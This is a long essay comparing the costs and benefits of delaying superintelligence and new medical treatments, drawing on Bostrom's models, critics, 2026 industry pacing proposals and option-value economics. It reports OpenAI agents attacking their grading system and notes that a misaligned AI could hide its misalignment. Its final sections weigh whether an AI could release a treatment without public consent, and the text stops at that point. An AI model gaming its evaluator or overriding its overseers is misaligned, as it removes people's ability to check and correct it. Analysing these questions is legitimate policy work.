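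## Proposals to slow advanced AI

Some people want to delay superintelligence, which is AI that far outperforms humans at almost every intellectual task. It might produce cures for many diseases at once. If it could also end ageing, as some hope, delaying it would lead to far more deaths than delaying any drug the FDA has held back. But it might also kill everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked out how much would be lost through delay in two papers, published 23 years apart. His answers are very different, mainly because he counts different people in each paper.

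### If future generations count

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) argues that stars are burning while nobody uses their energy. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, each second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. This seems to make an overwhelming case for developing technology as fast as possible.

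Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because humanity might go extinct and never settle the stars. If people could flourish for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of that time. A rise of one percentage point in the risk of extinction would lose the same amount on average. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom judged that reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. On this view, the loss from pausing AI for a century is trivial compared with even a slight reduction in the risk of extinction.

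This argument counts it as a loss when people never come to exist. On a person-affecting view, a decision should weigh only its effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. Extinction is then bad because it kills those people, and a delay is also bad if they die of old age during it. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that someone with this view should care more about speed and would have to balance it against the risk of extinction.

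### If only people alive today count

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighs the risks of building superintelligence against the costs of delay. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition, since a patient who refuses the surgery still has the condition. Other writers had compared it to Russian roulette, which a person can safely refuse to play.

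His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they lived, which works out at about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everybody at once, launching raises life expectancy when:

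(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. The general version is:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly risk of dying without superintelligence (1 in 40) and m₁ is the risk after a successful launch (1 in 1,400). The letters q₀ and q₁ stand for the quality of life before and after. The formula gives these thresholds:

| Remaining life after a successful launch | Life is as good as now | Life is twice as good |
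|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 99% |
| 60 years | 33% | 67% |

In the second row, AI adds only 20 years to people's lives, perhaps because it cures many diseases but can't reverse ageing. The threshold then falls to about a third. So the 97% comes almost entirely from the assumption that ageing would end, which nobody can yet test.

Bostrom told critics he was only pointing out that life expectancy would rise at any risk below 97%, not calling a 97% risk acceptable. Because life expectancy is an average, it would rise by 16 years at a 96% risk, even though by far the most likely result is that everyone dies immediately.

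A day's delay would lead to 170,000 more deaths only if superintelligence would eventually prevent nearly every death and the delay would hold up every later step by a full day. But doctors could keep testing drugs that today's AI had helped to find while companies held back more powerful systems, just as Pfizer kept making vaccine during the FDA's review.

### How long is it worth waiting?

In practice, AI can be launched after a delay. In Bostrom's next model, the risk of extinction falls by a fixed proportion each year as researchers learn to make AI safer, while people keep dying at the usual rate. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the safety gained outweighs the chance of dying before the launch.

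His equation gives these waiting times for three levels of starting risk:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% | Risk left at launch, if waiting pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years | 69% |
| 5% | Launch now | 9 years | 18 years | 32% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2½ years | 4 years | 4½ years | 3% |

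(A yearly fall of 5% means that a risk of 50% becomes 47.5% after one year.)

In the model, a short wait is enough if safety work goes very fast, and launching at once is often best if it goes very slowly, because waiting then achieves little. Long waits make sense only if safety work goes at a moderate pace and the starting risk is high.

With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 5% a year, the model recommends launching after nine years, when there is still a 32% chance that everybody will die. Waiting 22 years instead would cut the risk to about 16% and reduce average life expectancy by only a tenth, from about 774 years to 696. Someone who cared even moderately about future generations would probably choose to wait. But the longer wait would be hard on the old and the ill, because at the model's death rate about 42% of the people alive today would die during those 22 years, compared with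 20% during the first nine.

Bostrom's death rate is too high for short delays. He turns an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant annual risk of death of 1 in 40, or 2.5%. In a population of about 8.2 billion, that would mean 205 million deaths a year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the population. The model's figure is higher because it applies the same death rate from the first day, although most people are young and will not die for decades.

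Using the actual death rate instead of the model's can reverse the model's conclusion. Suppose a two-year delay would cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 18%. At the actual rate, about 124 million people, or 1.5% of those alive, would die during the delay, and the average person would gain from it. At the model's rate, nearly 5% would die and the average person would lose. The case for hurrying is therefore weaker than the table suggests, at least for delays of a few years.

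Bostrom then adds several complications, including discounting, which gives less weight to benefits the further off they are. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth only about 33 years today, and 40 years are worth 18. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97% to 44%. In the example with a 50% starting risk and 5% yearly progress, the best wait grows from 9 years to 15. However, if life after the launch would be much better than life today, impatience can also favour an earlier launch.

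Risk aversion is another issue. Few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom allows for this by making each extra year worth a little less than the one before, using a typical value from health economics. This adjustment is mild, and on its own it lowers the 97% threshold only to about 93%. A person that cautious, with 40 years left, would still accept a coin toss between immediate death and 105 more years. Some people might, but this level of caution seems a poor guide to what most would accept for themselves, let alone for their children.

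### A short pause late on

The models above assume that safety improves steadily. Bostrom thinks it would improve fastest just after companies have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it widely. Once the system exists, researchers can examine it, run it under restrictions and use it in their own work, whereas before that they have to guess what it will be like. He expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns.

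For many settings, he finds that the best policy is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some versions, speeding up the early work is also beneficial because the useful pause can start sooner.

Bostrom also models a series of safety tests. A system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time, so a single pass is weak evidence of safety, but repeated failures are a strong warning. In this model, the best plan is a rule for responding to the results instead of a fixed date. Drug regulators work roughly this way, and the Vioxx case supports his warning that tests are useful only if somebody acts on them.

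Bostrom estimates that if people became confident that ageing-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, they would lose less by waiting 50 years for superintelligence than they would now lose by waiting ten. An AI that provided a treatment this effective would therefore weaken the main argument for rushing to build more powerful AI. Critics complained that he treats such a breakthrough as a side case and doesn't estimate how likely it is. That seems fair, since his argument for hurrying depends on there being no other way to live much longer.

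Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations to later work and says that his paper does not by itself support any particular policy. He also lists ways in which a pause could go badly. A pause that came too early could use up the public's patience. Governments might exempt their militaries, or less careful countries might keep developing AI while others paused. Companies could accumulate computing power during the pause and then advance dangerously fast when it ended. A short moratorium could also become a permanent ban.

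### Who agreed to the risk?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that nobody has asked the people whose lives are at stake. He accepts that superintelligence could extend lives enormously if it went well, but he thinks launching it requires the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He doesn't require unanimity, because that would amount to a permanent ban. He also points out that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent.

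The surgery comparison makes this omission more obvious. A surgeon who calculates that an operation will lengthen a patient's life still needs her consent. If she refuses because she prefers a few certain months with her family, the surgeon can't overrule her by recalculating her life expectancy. Building superintelligence would also be like operating on eight billion patients at once, and those who refused would share the risks.

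Waiting also imposes a risk that people haven't agreed to. Someone dying of cancer this year did not consent to a ten-year pause, and a majority vote could easily go against her, because most voters are healthier. Bostrom raises a version of this problem in which the people in charge are always young and well enough to prefer waiting, so each generation of them might postpone the launch again. Häggström's majority would give a launch much better backing than a company's decision could, but it wouldn't protect the people who lose most from delay.

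Several of Bostrom's other critics made a related complaint about what he measures. His models count years of life and their quality, but many people also want their children to flourish, want humanity to continue, or want to live in a world they understand, and they might give up many years of life for those things. Häggström thinks ordinary people would find the question absurd, and he would call it paternalism to tell them they are confused about their own interests.

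Bostrom replied that although people's love for their children favours a later launch, their love for their parents favours an earlier one. He also said that the person-affecting view isn't his overall position, and that he was working out what one respectable moral view implies so that people could weigh it against others. He argued that governments already act more as if they were serving their present citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live.

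He is probably right about governments, but the reply has limits. A government can care less about people in the distant future than about voters and still care whether those people exist. The interests of parents and children also don't cancel out, since a grandmother who would gladly risk her own last five years may refuse to risk her granddaughter's next seventy.

One critic tested the 97% threshold with a hypothetical AI that could give 3% of humanity 1,400 years of life by killing everyone else. Average life expectancy would be the same as in a gamble with a 97% chance of killing everybody. Most people would find the first option monstrous, yet the gamble looks worse to anyone who cares about the future, because it would probably leave no survivors. Bostrom answered that killing a selected group may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, and that some people object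 to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. Both replies are reasonable, but they imply that more than life expectancy matters, which makes the thresholds much less useful for deciding what to do.

### What the public has been asked

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. More than 100,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers behind modern AI.

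The second condition comes closer than any other prominent proposal to the principle that AI should wait for societies to deliberate, because the public could still reject superintelligence even if every expert thought it was safe. The statement doesn't define strong buy-in, though. It might mean a majority in opinion polls, a vote in national parliaments or something like Häggström's majority of humankind. Polls are much quicker than the others, but they record what people think before they have discussed the matter.

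The institute also published a poll of 2,000 American adults. About 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% wanted development to go as fast as possible. In 2023, pollsters working for another group that favours regulation found that 72% of American voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. Both sponsors wanted this kind of answer, but the wording of the questions alone does not easily explain such large majorities.

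Neither poll asked people to weigh safety against a much longer life. In 2013 the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether they would want treatments that let them live to at least 120. 56% said no and 38% said yes, but 68% thought that most other people would want them. Those answers are old, and people might change their minds if a treatment existed and kept them healthy. Still, most respondents turned down living to 120, while Bostrom's calculation assumes that people value 1,400 years of life highly. The gap between what respondents wanted and what they expected others to want also suggests that a prediction of what people would choose could be wrong if it relies on what seems obviously desirable.

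### The AI companies change course

*Pacing the Frontier* is a July 2026 statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They thought that companies might be close to automating AI research, which could make AI advance faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing that research. The tools would make it possible to slow down later, which has option value even if nobody uses them.

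By September Amodei wanted to use it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. AI was already speeding up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack, including the system that was grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. His plan has three steps:

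1. Companies let outside evaluators work inside them, with access like that of employees.
2. Companies and governments in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress.
3. Democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, chiefly China.

Delay matters personally to Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he also thinks that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time to make AI safer. In 2023 he saw little sense in a pause because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them. His reasoning resembles Bostrom's case for a late pause, and it fits the history of drug approval, where delays were most useful when somebody was learning from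 them.

He adds that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that slowing down would give it more time to deliberate. An earlier essay, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Slowing AI is one way to let such institutions keep up. Another is to help them decide faster, which would delay cures less.

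*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within hours of its publication on 12 September. They did not say how slow AI development should be. At the time, Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced AI, so the companies also had an interest in proposing something milder.

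The White House responded on 29 September with a voluntary accord. President Trump and six AI companies signed the accord, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A voluntary accord is a weak way to slow a race, because any company that holds back may lose customers to one that doesn't.

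At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and outside evaluators inside AI companies. The legislation would also set speed limits to stop AI from completely taking over its own development, and pace the most advanced work more generally. Amodei still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might develop advanced AI first and partly because people would lose benefits.

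Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks Amodei's proposal falls well short. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so the two countries would have to slow down together. He wants the United States to pause its research as soon as possible and then negotiate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Much of the disagreement is about how fast safety research can go. Amodei's year or two would achieve a lot if the danger could fall by half each year, but if it falls by 5% a year, two years would take a 20% risk only down to 18%.

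### Could a pause become permanent?

Opponents of slowing down worry less about a two-year delay than about losing the benefits of advanced AI altogether. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) argues that a pause would probably bring on an AI winter, a long period in which investors give up on the field, because rapid progress depends on huge investments and investors are easily scared off and difficult to win back. wolajacy concludes that never building superintelligence would be worse than running a moderate risk of extinction now.

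On a person-affecting view, a long AI winter would be almost as bad for many people as a permanent ban. At the death rate in Bostrom's model, more than half of the people alive today would die within 30 years. The real share would be smaller, but the older half of humanity would still bear most of the loss.

Even someone who accepts the view in *Astronomical Waste* should worry about a permanent ban, because Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes anything that drastically and permanently limits humanity's potential, as well as extinction. If a pause lowered the risk of extinction by five percentage points but had a 10% chance of lasting forever, it could raise the overall risk of existential catastrophe.

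In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks a permanent stop is very unlikely, because people won't forget about AI if it is as useful as its supporters believe. She compares worrying about a permanent stop to being on fire and not wanting the fire put out in case you can never get warm again. She also thinks the harm from regulating AI too much is minuscule compared with that from regulating it too little.

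Grace is probably right that a ban would not last forever, since later generations would have their own reasons to lift it. But temporary restrictions can drag on, as the Philippine ban on growing Golden Rice did. Her point about regulation follows if future generations count, but if only living people do, it depends on the size of the risk. If the risk of extinction is 5% and falls by a twentieth each year, a year's delay would reduce it by 0.25 percentage points, while about 0.8% of the population would die during that year. If superintelligence could have saved those people, the delay would do more harm than good.

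David Sacks, a former Trump official, raised a different problem with delay when the companies endorsed pacing. He argued that less scrupulous rivals would catch up, and he dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, people would know that they really wanted rules that protected them from competitors. Amodei agrees that democracies can't slow down by more than their lead without creating a serious security risk.

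In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America's main advantage over China is about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than a research lead of a few months. As AI takes over more of the research, a country with more computing power can run more AI researchers, so the United States might slow down for a while and lose little or no speed overall. He acknowledges that this could fail if export controls broke down or if China pooled its computers and America couldn't. If Parrack is right, fear of China is a weaker reason to hurry, but delay would still harm patients waiting for cures.

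### Would an FDA for AI work?

Hinton has called for the government to approve advanced AI the way the FDA approves drugs, and Altman suggested a licensing agency to the Senate in 2023. Either plan would shift the burden of proof, as American drug law did in 1962, by requiring a company to show that its system was safe before releasing it. Regulators could then wrongly approve or wrongly delay a system, as they can with a drug.

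Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who studied the FDA's deadlines and reputation, examined approval regulation for AI with Carson Ezell in a 2024 paper, *An FDA for AI?* Under their definition of approval regulation, a company must run a minimum of experiments and then get a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. They found several reasons why simply copying drug approval would work poorly for the most advanced AI.

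The first problem is defining the product to be approved. A pill has the same ingredients in every pharmacy, but a company can retrain an AI model, connect it to new tools or run thousands of copies together. An agency that approved a single chatbot would learn little about how many agents built from the same model would behave together. But requiring a new approval for every change could delay many harmless improvements.

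Carpenter and Ezell also point out that nobody knows the full range of AI harms to look for, or how likely they are. Researchers can count heart attacks among a few thousand people in a drug trial and estimate how many more there will be among a million. There is no comparable way to estimate the chance that an AI will escape human control. Testers would have to rely on the AI's behaviour in small experiments, which is a kind of surrogate endpoint, and surrogates misled doctors about flecainide. A drug also can't hide its harms in a trial, but Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals conflict with ours, might understand its situation well enough to hide its misalignment.

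AI can also harm people who never used it, and several companies may share responsibility, since one may train a model that others adapt and sell. The harm can happen before anyone applies for a licence. OpenAI's agents, for example, tried to break into the system that was grading them during tests. An AI agency would therefore need power over training and testing, much as the FDA has over drug trials. The outside evaluators Amodei proposes might suit this better than a single licensing decision at the end. He takes the idea from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

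Carpenter and Ezell don't reject approval altogether. They expect that governments could overcome some of these problems by trying other kinds of AI regulation first and developing better tests. Drug law also grew in stages over decades, as officials learned what to ask for.

Drug companies have a strong reason to produce good evidence because they can't sell a product without it, and that part of the model would carry over well to AI. AI companies under pressure from competitors would be tempted to skip safety work once they had approval, as Roche reportedly did with its follow-up studies of the AIDS drug ddC. Requiring them to finish the work before they get a licence would remove that temptation.

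An approval agency would still mainly judge whether a system was safe. Its experts could help establish the scientific consensus that the October 2025 statement calls for, but they couldn't supply the public buy-in. People might accept that superintelligence was safe and still not want it, just as they might believe that the ageing treatment works and want another year to settle who gets it first.

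## What the cases share and how to add up the cost of waiting

Critics of delay have mostly estimated the loss by multiplying the benefit per year by the number of years people waited. How much to trust that estimate depends on what the wait achieved and whether people could avoid it.

| Case | Who waited for whom | What the delay bought | Could people undo a mistake? | Could individuals opt in or out? | How good is the estimate? |
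|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 drug law | Patients, for companies to prove that drugs worked | Proof of benefit and supervised trials | They could withdraw a drug but not undo injuries | Only by joining a trial | Poor, because most of the drugs never existed |
| Beta-blockers | Heart attack survivors, for the FDA | Protection from practolol, largely by luck | As above | Partly, since doctors could prescribe propranolol | Poor: 4,000 to 100,000 deaths |
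| AIDS drugs | People with HIV, for trials | Knowledge of which drugs worked | They could stop a drug, but resistant virus remained | Yes, once early access began | Nobody has a reliable total |
| Slow reviews before 1992 | Patients, for FDA reviewers | Fewer serious side effects, but also months of unread files | They could withdraw a drug, as with Vioxx, but too late for many | Rarely | Good for time, poor for lives |
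| Covid vaccines | The public, for regulators | Safety data and a second look at the results | Countries could pause a vaccine | People could refuse one but not get one early | The best of the group, though disputed |
| Golden Rice | Children short of vitamin A, for breeders, officials and courts | A better plant, then a check on procedure | Farmers could mostly stop growing it | Shoppers could, neighbouring farmers less easily | Poor before 2021 |
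| Superintelligence | The old and the ill, for safety researchers | Perhaps a lower risk of extinction | Not if everyone died | No | Mostly assumptions |

The most quoted death totals are much smaller when we count only the deaths that a different decision could have prevented, as with beta-blockers and the Covid vaccines. Many deaths still remain, and a seven-month delay in approving a beta-blocker matters to a family that lost someone because of it, even if critics had said the delay was ten years.

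What people got for waiting varied too, from the results of a trial to nothing at all while an application sat unread.

### One patient's consent and everybody's

A patient can accept a risk for herself, and Gulfo, Briggeman and Roberts base their argument on this in *The Proper Role of the FDA for the 21st Century* (2016), published by the free-market Mercatus Center. They think the FDA should decide only whether a drug is safe and does what its label claims. Each patient and her doctor should then decide whether the benefits are worth the risks, because people with the same illness accept different risks. In their view, the agency has taken over that private decision by demanding proof that the average patient will live longer or feel better.

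They are right that patients differ, but a doctor can't weigh a benefit that nobody has measured. Flecainide steadied the heartbeat, as its makers promised, but it also killed some patients, and no doctor could have seen that from her own patients alone. So even individual consent depends on evidence from many people.

Individual consent also works only when the risk stays with the person who accepts it. That is roughly true of a cancer drug, less true of the ageing treatment and not true at all of superintelligence. For superintelligence, only a collective decision could count as consent, and it would bind the people who voted against it.

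Drug regulators can also reverse their decisions. If 10,000 volunteers try a drug and the regulator withdraws it after a year, the damage is limited to what a year's use did to those 10,000 people. A society-wide decision about AI may have no such limit, because it exposes everyone and may be irreversible. Many AI decisions are more modest, though. An AI that suggests a treatment the patient can ignore is much closer to the drug cases.

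### What to count

A fair estimate of the cost of waiting follows four rules:

1. Count only the delay that the procedure itself causes. If a factory needs 18 months to start making the ageing treatment, a two-year debate that begins on the same day delays it by six months.
2. Count only the benefits that people would have received in that time. Early supplies are short and doctors take up new treatments slowly. People who survive the wait also still get the treatment afterwards, so they don't lose all of its benefit.
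3. Subtract the harms that people avoid because the product isn't in use yet, such as side effects.
4. Subtract the value of anything people learn while they wait, if it could change the decision.

The third rule is easy to break by crediting a delay with preventing harm that would have happened anyway. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) shows how much this can matter. It weighs the health and income that a year of science brings against the chance that new discoveries will make the world much more dangerous. If pausing science for a year would put off that dangerous period, science breaks even when the added danger is about 0.13% a year. Specialists put the danger at 0.0385%, and forecasters with good track records put it at 0.0021%, so science is worth continuing on either estimate. But if the dangerous period has already arrived, a pause avoids none of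 it, and a year of science does more good than harm even at 0.13%.

The fourth rule needs more explanation, because learning is the usual reason for waiting and the hardest part to put a number on.

### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions that nobody can take back, such as building on wild land. Suppose a company wants to clear a forest for farming. Clearing it now is worth $100 million, including $10 million from the first year's crops. There is a 50% chance that the forest contains a plant with a valuable medical use. If it does, the standing forest is worth $150 million, and if it doesn't, $20 million. A botanist could find out within a year. (All these figures are invented.)

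| Choice | The plant is there | The plant isn't there | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the forest now | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Keep it for good | $150 million | $20 million | $85 million |
| Wait a year, then decide | $150 million (keep it) | $90 million (clear it) | $120 million |

Someone who had to make a final choice today would clear the forest, since $100 million is more than $85 million. Waiting for the botanist's survey is better than either, with an average value of $120 million. A company that waited without the survey would clear the forest a year late, for $90 million. The $30 million difference is the option value. After subtracting the $10 million of lost crops, waiting is worth $20 million more than clearing today.

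Waiting isn't always better. If the first year's crops made up more than $50 million of the total, the company should clear the forest immediately, even though it could never restore it. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, defended the original argument against the misunderstanding that it rules out every irreversible action. Arrow and Fisher had claimed only that irreversibility is a cost to weigh against the benefits.

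Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) shows that option value exists even for someone who cares only about the average result, not the risk. But waiting has option value only if there is something to learn and the person deciding is still free to act on it. If the botanist can't tell whether the plant is there, the company loses a year's crops for nothing by waiting.

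In many decisions, acting and waiting both have effects that can't be undone. OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of climate change, where waiting for better science avoids spending that might be wasted but allows warming that nobody can reverse. The ageing treatment is similar, since a release would be hard to undo, but people who die during the debate can't be brought back. Someone who cites option value as a reason to wait has to count the irreversible effects of both choices.

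Option value may also be smaller than people expect. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value was a reason to conserve more, but mattered much less than the ordinary work of valuing the forest properly.

Opponents can also exploit this model, most effectively by raising a new objection just before the decision. Wesseler and Zilberman used a version of the model in their estimate for Golden Rice. In their example, a government fears a cost that has a 50% chance of turning out not to exist. If the government expects an answer in about ten years, their formula counts each dollar of feared cost as $1.63 of known cost. If it expects the answer in about a year, the figure rises to $1.94, because going ahead seems foolish when certainty is so close.

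A public debate about the ageing treatment would have the same weakness. In the 23rd month, somebody could always raise a new worry that deserved another year. One protection would be to agree at the start which kinds of finding would justify an extension. People could still raise late objections, some of which might be correct, but it would be harder to extend the debate merely by raising one.

### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

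The botanist can survey the forest while it stands, but an oil company can't be sure how much oil lies off a coast until it drills. Fisher and Hanemann used the oil example to show that the case for at least a small start is stronger when people can learn only by going ahead. They thought such situations were less common in environmental disputes, where research usually doesn't require any development.

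Economists who model AI disagree about which situation we are in. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn about the dangers as time passes without a disaster, however little they use the technology. They also assume that some industries won't be able to give it up once they have adopted it. On these assumptions, society should adopt the technology gradually and speed up only when it is fairly sure that no disaster is coming. A technology that improves faster should also often spread more slowly, because a more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong.

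Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that the harms appear only in real use. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a technology brings one unit of benefit a year but, if it is harmful, also does three units of damage a year. If people could never learn whether it was harmful, they should adopt it only if the chance of harm were below a third. If a year of full use would reveal the harm and they could then stop, it would be worth trying at any chance below a half, because they would suffer the damage for at most one year. When people can't stop, Gans finds that a partial release is sometimes best, since it may expose the problem before everyone is committed.

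Gans has in mind harms such as misinformation and lost jobs. His argument doesn't apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

The ageing treatment involves both kinds of learning. Practolol's worst injuries took about four years to appear. If the ageing treatment had a similar flaw, two years of talking would not reveal it, and people would find out only by giving the treatment to volunteers and watching them. But they can discuss who should get it first, and what should happen to pensions, before anybody takes a dose. People would learn more by holding the debate during a trial than from either alone, and doing both would take no longer than the slower of the two.

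### How much proof to ask for

The same weighing of harms can set the standard of proof. Pearce's figure for pancreatic cancer comes from *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), which estimates the standard that would do patients the least harm for each of 25 deadly diseases. Each standard is a threshold for the share of useless drugs that would pass a trial by luck. The usual threshold is 2.5%.

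Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in an earlier version of the study, explain how they found the best balance:

1. They measured the harm of approving a useless drug by its side effects. On a scale where 0 is full health and 1 is death, they used 0.07 for every disease, based on American figures for the harm done by medical treatment.
2. They measured the harm of rejecting a good drug by how bad the disease is with the treatments people already have. Counting deaths and disability, they got 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer.
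3. They added the harm done during the trial, both to volunteers who take a useless drug and to everyone who has to wait while the trial recruits more people.
4. They assumed a 50% chance that the drug works, then looked for the trial size and the standard of proof that gave the lowest expected harm.

The final study put the best threshold for pancreatic cancer at 23.9% to 27.8%, roughly ten times as lenient as the usual 2.5%. For prostate cancer it was 1.2% to 1.5%, about twice as strict. The earlier version also recommended a much smaller trial for pancreatic cancer, with about 1,000 patients in each group compared with about 2,400 for prostate cancer, partly because pancreatic cancer is rarer and partly because a long trial does more harm to patients who have it. Working backwards from the usual standard, Montazerhodjat and Lo found that it would suit a disease that was even milder than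 prostate cancer and affected only 15,000 to 25,000 Americans.

The weakest assumption is that the drug has a 50% chance of working. On the FDA's typical figures, fewer than a third of drugs that enter the last phase of trials get through it. If the chance is 30%, a rejected drug is less likely to have been a good one, and the best threshold for pancreatic cancer falls to roughly 10%, about what the earlier version gives for diseases less than half as severe. This is still four times the usual figure, so it still supports the main conclusion that a regulator that applies one standard to every disease will be too strict for some patients and too lenient for others.

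The FDA has not gone this far. It has published draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine trial results with prior knowledge. But the first trial design it proposes still controls the rate of wrongful approvals, as a commentator complained in *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026).

### The ageing treatment in numbers

How sure the AI has to be before acting on its forecast also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the treatment would add 1 million life-years for each year it is in use, the debate would take two years, and the AI is 90% confident the public would approve.

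If the forecast is right, releasing the treatment now gains 2 million life-years. If it is wrong, the release causes a loss that waiting would have avoided. Acting now breaks even when the two sides are equal on average:

0.9 × 2 million = 0.1 × loss from a wrong guess

The loss then comes to 18 million life-years. If a wrong guess would cost less than that, acting now does better on average, and if it would cost more, waiting does. If the debate adds only three months, the break-even loss is 2.25 million. The answer also changes quickly with the AI's confidence:

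| Confidence that the public would approve | Break-even loss, two-year delay | Break-even loss, three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 million life-years | 250,000 |
| 80% | 8 million | 1 million |
| 90% | 18 million | 2.25 million |
| 95% | 38 million | 4.75 million |
| 99% | 198 million | 24.75 million |

A hidden flaw in a widely used treatment could cause a loss as large as 18 million life-years. If 20 million people took the drug and the flaw shortened each of their lives by eleven months, the loss would be slightly more than that. A flaw that shortened each life by six weeks would be enough to match the loss from the three-month delay.

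Going from 90% to 99% confidence makes the break-even loss eleven times as large, so it matters whether the AI can tell 90% from 99%. A good record would be weak evidence that it can. An AI that is right only 95% of the time still has a better than one in three chance of getting 20 forecasts in a row right, and societies rarely finish a long debate on a question this big, so there would be few forecasts to check.

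The 90% also covers only public approval. If the AI were 95% sure that people would approve and 95% sure that the treatment was safe, it would be only about 90% sure of both, assuming the two are unrelated. Its break-even loss would then be about 18 million life-years instead of 38 million.

The sum overstates the case for waiting in one respect, because it assumes that the debate would catch every mistake. If the debate caught only half of them, the break-even loss for the two-year delay would double to 36 million. A hurried debate might well miss more than a slow one. But even if a three-month debate caught only half the mistakes, its break-even loss would be 4.5 million, far below the 18 million for a two-year debate that caught them all.

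This is why the length of the delay matters. An AI that compares acting now with two years of debate makes the wrong comparison if the public could decide nearly as well in three months. Provisional use has a similar effect to a shorter delay. If volunteers could get half of the benefit during the debate, a full release would add only the other half, and the break-even loss for the two-year delay would fall to 9 million.

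Some reasons for rejecting the treatment are also hard to measure in life-years. The public might reject it because it would keep the same people in power for a century, and there is no agreed way to convert that into years of life. Someone who thinks, like Jonas, that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one would count the losses from a release more heavily. Counting them double would halve every figure in the table. None of these figures includes the wrong, if there is one, of deciding for others without any authority to do so.

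## Whether the cost of waiting can justify acting without public agreement

If the AI's figures for the ageing treatment are right, a two-year debate would lose millions of life-years, which gives everyone a reason to want the treatment sooner. Whether that loss also entitles the AI to release the treatment before the public agrees depends on why public agreement matters. Some political philosophers value it mainly because it tends to produce good decisions. Others think people have a right to a say even when that makes the result worse. Most of them had governments in mind, so applying their arguments to an AI takes some extrapolation.

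### If only results matter

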